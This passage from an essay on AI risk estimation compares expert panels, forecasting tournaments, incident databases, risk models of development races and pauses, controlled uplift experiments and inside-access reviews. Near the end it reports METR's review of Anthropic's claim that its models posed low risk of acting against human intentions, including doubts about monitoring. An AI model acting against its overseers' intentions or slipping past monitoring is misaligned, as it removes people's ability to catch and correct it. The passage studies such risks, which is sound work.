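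The tournament figures are much further from 21.5%. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues give them as 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, which makes 21.5% between 61 and 2,150 times as high. They warn that the comparison is difficult because the tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while their own study set the threshold at a million.

The difference in definitions could explain much of the gap between the MIT figure and the tournament experts' estimate, but less of the gap with the superforecasters' estimate. Past wars have become roughly a third as common with each tenfold increase in deaths. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, one with more than a million deaths would be about 28 times as likely as one with more than 800 million. That would raise the tournament experts' 0.35% to about 10%, within a factor of ten of the MIT figure. It would raise the superforecasters'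 0.01% to 0.3%, and the MIT figure would still be about 75 times as high. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how the death tolls of AI disasters are distributed.

Other differences affect the comparison. The MIT study also counts financial losses of 100 billion dollars and damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophes, and this broader definition makes a catastrophe more likely. It reports means, which tend to be higher here than the medians the tournament reported. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT appeared. On the other hand, the tournament figures cover every way AI might kill a tenth of humanity, whereas the 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks.

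The MIT panel's ratings may therefore be compatible with those of earlier experts, but there is little evidence that they agree with those of superforecasters. The MIT team could easily test this directly by giving a group of superforecasters the same questionnaire and comparing the two groups' medians, preferably for deaths alone.

### Counting what has already gone wrong

Incident records don't rely on forecasts. The MIT group behind the study also maintains an AI Incident Tracker, which links kinds of risk to more than 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan. These records can show that a harm is real, how it happened and which safeguards failed. For example, an expert who doubts that voice cloning helps fraudsters can read about cases in which it did.

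A database of reported incidents can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how often people use AI without trouble. If the number of recorded frauds doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested. Aviation authorities can calculate accidents per flight because they count the flights. There is no equivalent count for AI, although companies could publish figures on how much people use their systems.

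Incident databases are also weak at capturing slow changes. Unlike a fake video, the gradual centralisation of power has no specific date or victim, so it could go very far without producing a single entry.

Records are least useful for unprecedented disasters. In the four years since the release of ChatGPT, AI has not killed a million people. If the chance of such a disaster within five years were 20%, the probability of four years without one would still be 84%. If the chance were 0.1%, that probability would be 99.9%. The four years therefore favour the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, which shouldn't persuade anyone who had good reasons for the higher one.

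Every incident record also depends on judgement. If a company's hiring software rejects qualified women, someone has to decide whether this is an AI incident or an ordinary case of discrimination, whether the software caused it, and how severe it was. Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity scale partly from frameworks for classifying incidents, so panel ratings and incident records share some of the difficulties of comparing different kinds of harm.

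### Models that calculate the risk

SaferAI's ransomware model combined experts' estimates of the parts of one danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead models a race between an AI developer in the lead and a follower, along with agreements to pause. One of its inputs is how long development would take at full speed. The baseline is 18 months, and the model gives these probabilities of a global catastrophe when that period doubles:

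| Policy | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep racing | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone, at the best moment | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

Changing a single assumption raises the estimated risk of a joint 24-month pause almost fourfold. A minister who read only "6.7%" would not know how heavily the figure depends on that assumption. But the policies rank in the same order in both columns, and this result is more useful because models are often better at comparing choices than at estimating the size of a risk.

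Models can also depend on judgement for their inputs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) sets one of its risk targets at 40%, a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about a system in which developers must make a documented case that their models are safe. The paper applies the figure to a different situation, in which development stops, and calls this a modelling assumption. It also lists imposed targets, assumed inputs and fitted values separately from the model's results, and describes the outcome as an illustrative scenario. More modellers should do this, because readers can mistake a percentage with a decimal point for a measurement when it is based on someone's opinion.

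Expert judgement can also be needed at the final step, to decide whether a company has met a risk limit. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk each frontier company may cause per month, for example to 1%, with independent assessors judging compliance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates what such a limit would require. In its example, the hazard from the final AI model would be about 57 times the limit without protection, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times.

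The assessors would have to form an opinion from tests and documents, much as a panel does, because a year without a catastrophe would barely help them tell whether a company had kept to the limit or doubled it. At the limit of 1% a month, a company has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and at 2% it still has a 78% chance.

### Experiments on what AI lets people do

Randomised experiments can measure some of what panels rate by opinion. In early 2024, OpenAI ran one in which 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions about the steps needed to create a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

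That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. With n people in each half, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least this large, in standard deviations:

2.8 × √(2/n)

With 25 people, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.8, which researchers would usually call large. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people. Even a test with thousands of participants would have measured only answers on paper, not whether the students could carry out the work in a laboratory or whether anyone able to do it also wants to kill.

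Experiments also rely on experts to choose the tasks, score the answers and decide how large an improvement would be worrying. But their mistakes are easier to catch than in a panel rating, because other researchers can repeat the experiment and dispute the scoring.

Experiments can also expose mistakes that a panel would miss. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial can't be used to estimate their effect on programmers today. But it shows that experts can be wrong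 about the direction of an effect even when they agree on it and use the technology every day.

The olympiad forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Neither example supports a simple rule such as adding a few points to experts' estimates about AI. The examples suggest running an experiment whenever possible and asking a panel only about questions that experiments can't answer.

### Letting outsiders look inside

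Some of the most important evidence is kept inside AI companies, but outside reviewers who are given access can read internal test results, question staff and check whether safeguards work as described. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

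That month METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed only a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or Anthropic's training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

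An ordinary panel could have agreed that the risk was low and missed all of this. METR's reason matters as much as its conclusion. If a model is safe only because it lacks ability, its successor may not be safe.

Doubt about whether the methods would detect a high risk also limits how reassuring their results can be. For example, a reader might think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the methods would detect a high risk 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a reassuring result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would detect it only half the time, the chance falls only to 11%.

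Reviews like this also have limits. METR judged one company at one time, and another group with the same access might have weighed the evidence differently. A reviewer who depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it, though METR's harsh words suggest that this does not always happen. The "best guess" is still expert judgement from a handful of people who have seen more evidence than most panel members.

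### Which method for which question

The other methods can take over some of a panel's work, but none of them can settle who ought to act:

| Method | How likely is the harm? | How good is the evidence? | Who should act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | A rough estimate that depends on wording and recruitment | Useful if experts grade studies against published criteria | Shows professional opinion, including values |
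| Forecasting tournament | Good for short-term events, untested for catastrophes | Poorly suited | Can predict who will act, not who should |
| Incident records | Useful for frequent harms, nearly useless for unprecedented ones | Confirm that a harm is real | Show who was involved |
| Risk model | Better for comparing policies than for the size of a risk | Reveals which missing data matter most | Estimates whose action would help most |
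| Controlled test | Measures one step towards a harm | Strong for narrow claims about cause and effect | Shows which safeguards a developer could use |
| Review with inside access | An informed judgement about one company at one time | Checks claims that outsiders can't | Shows whether a company did what it promised |
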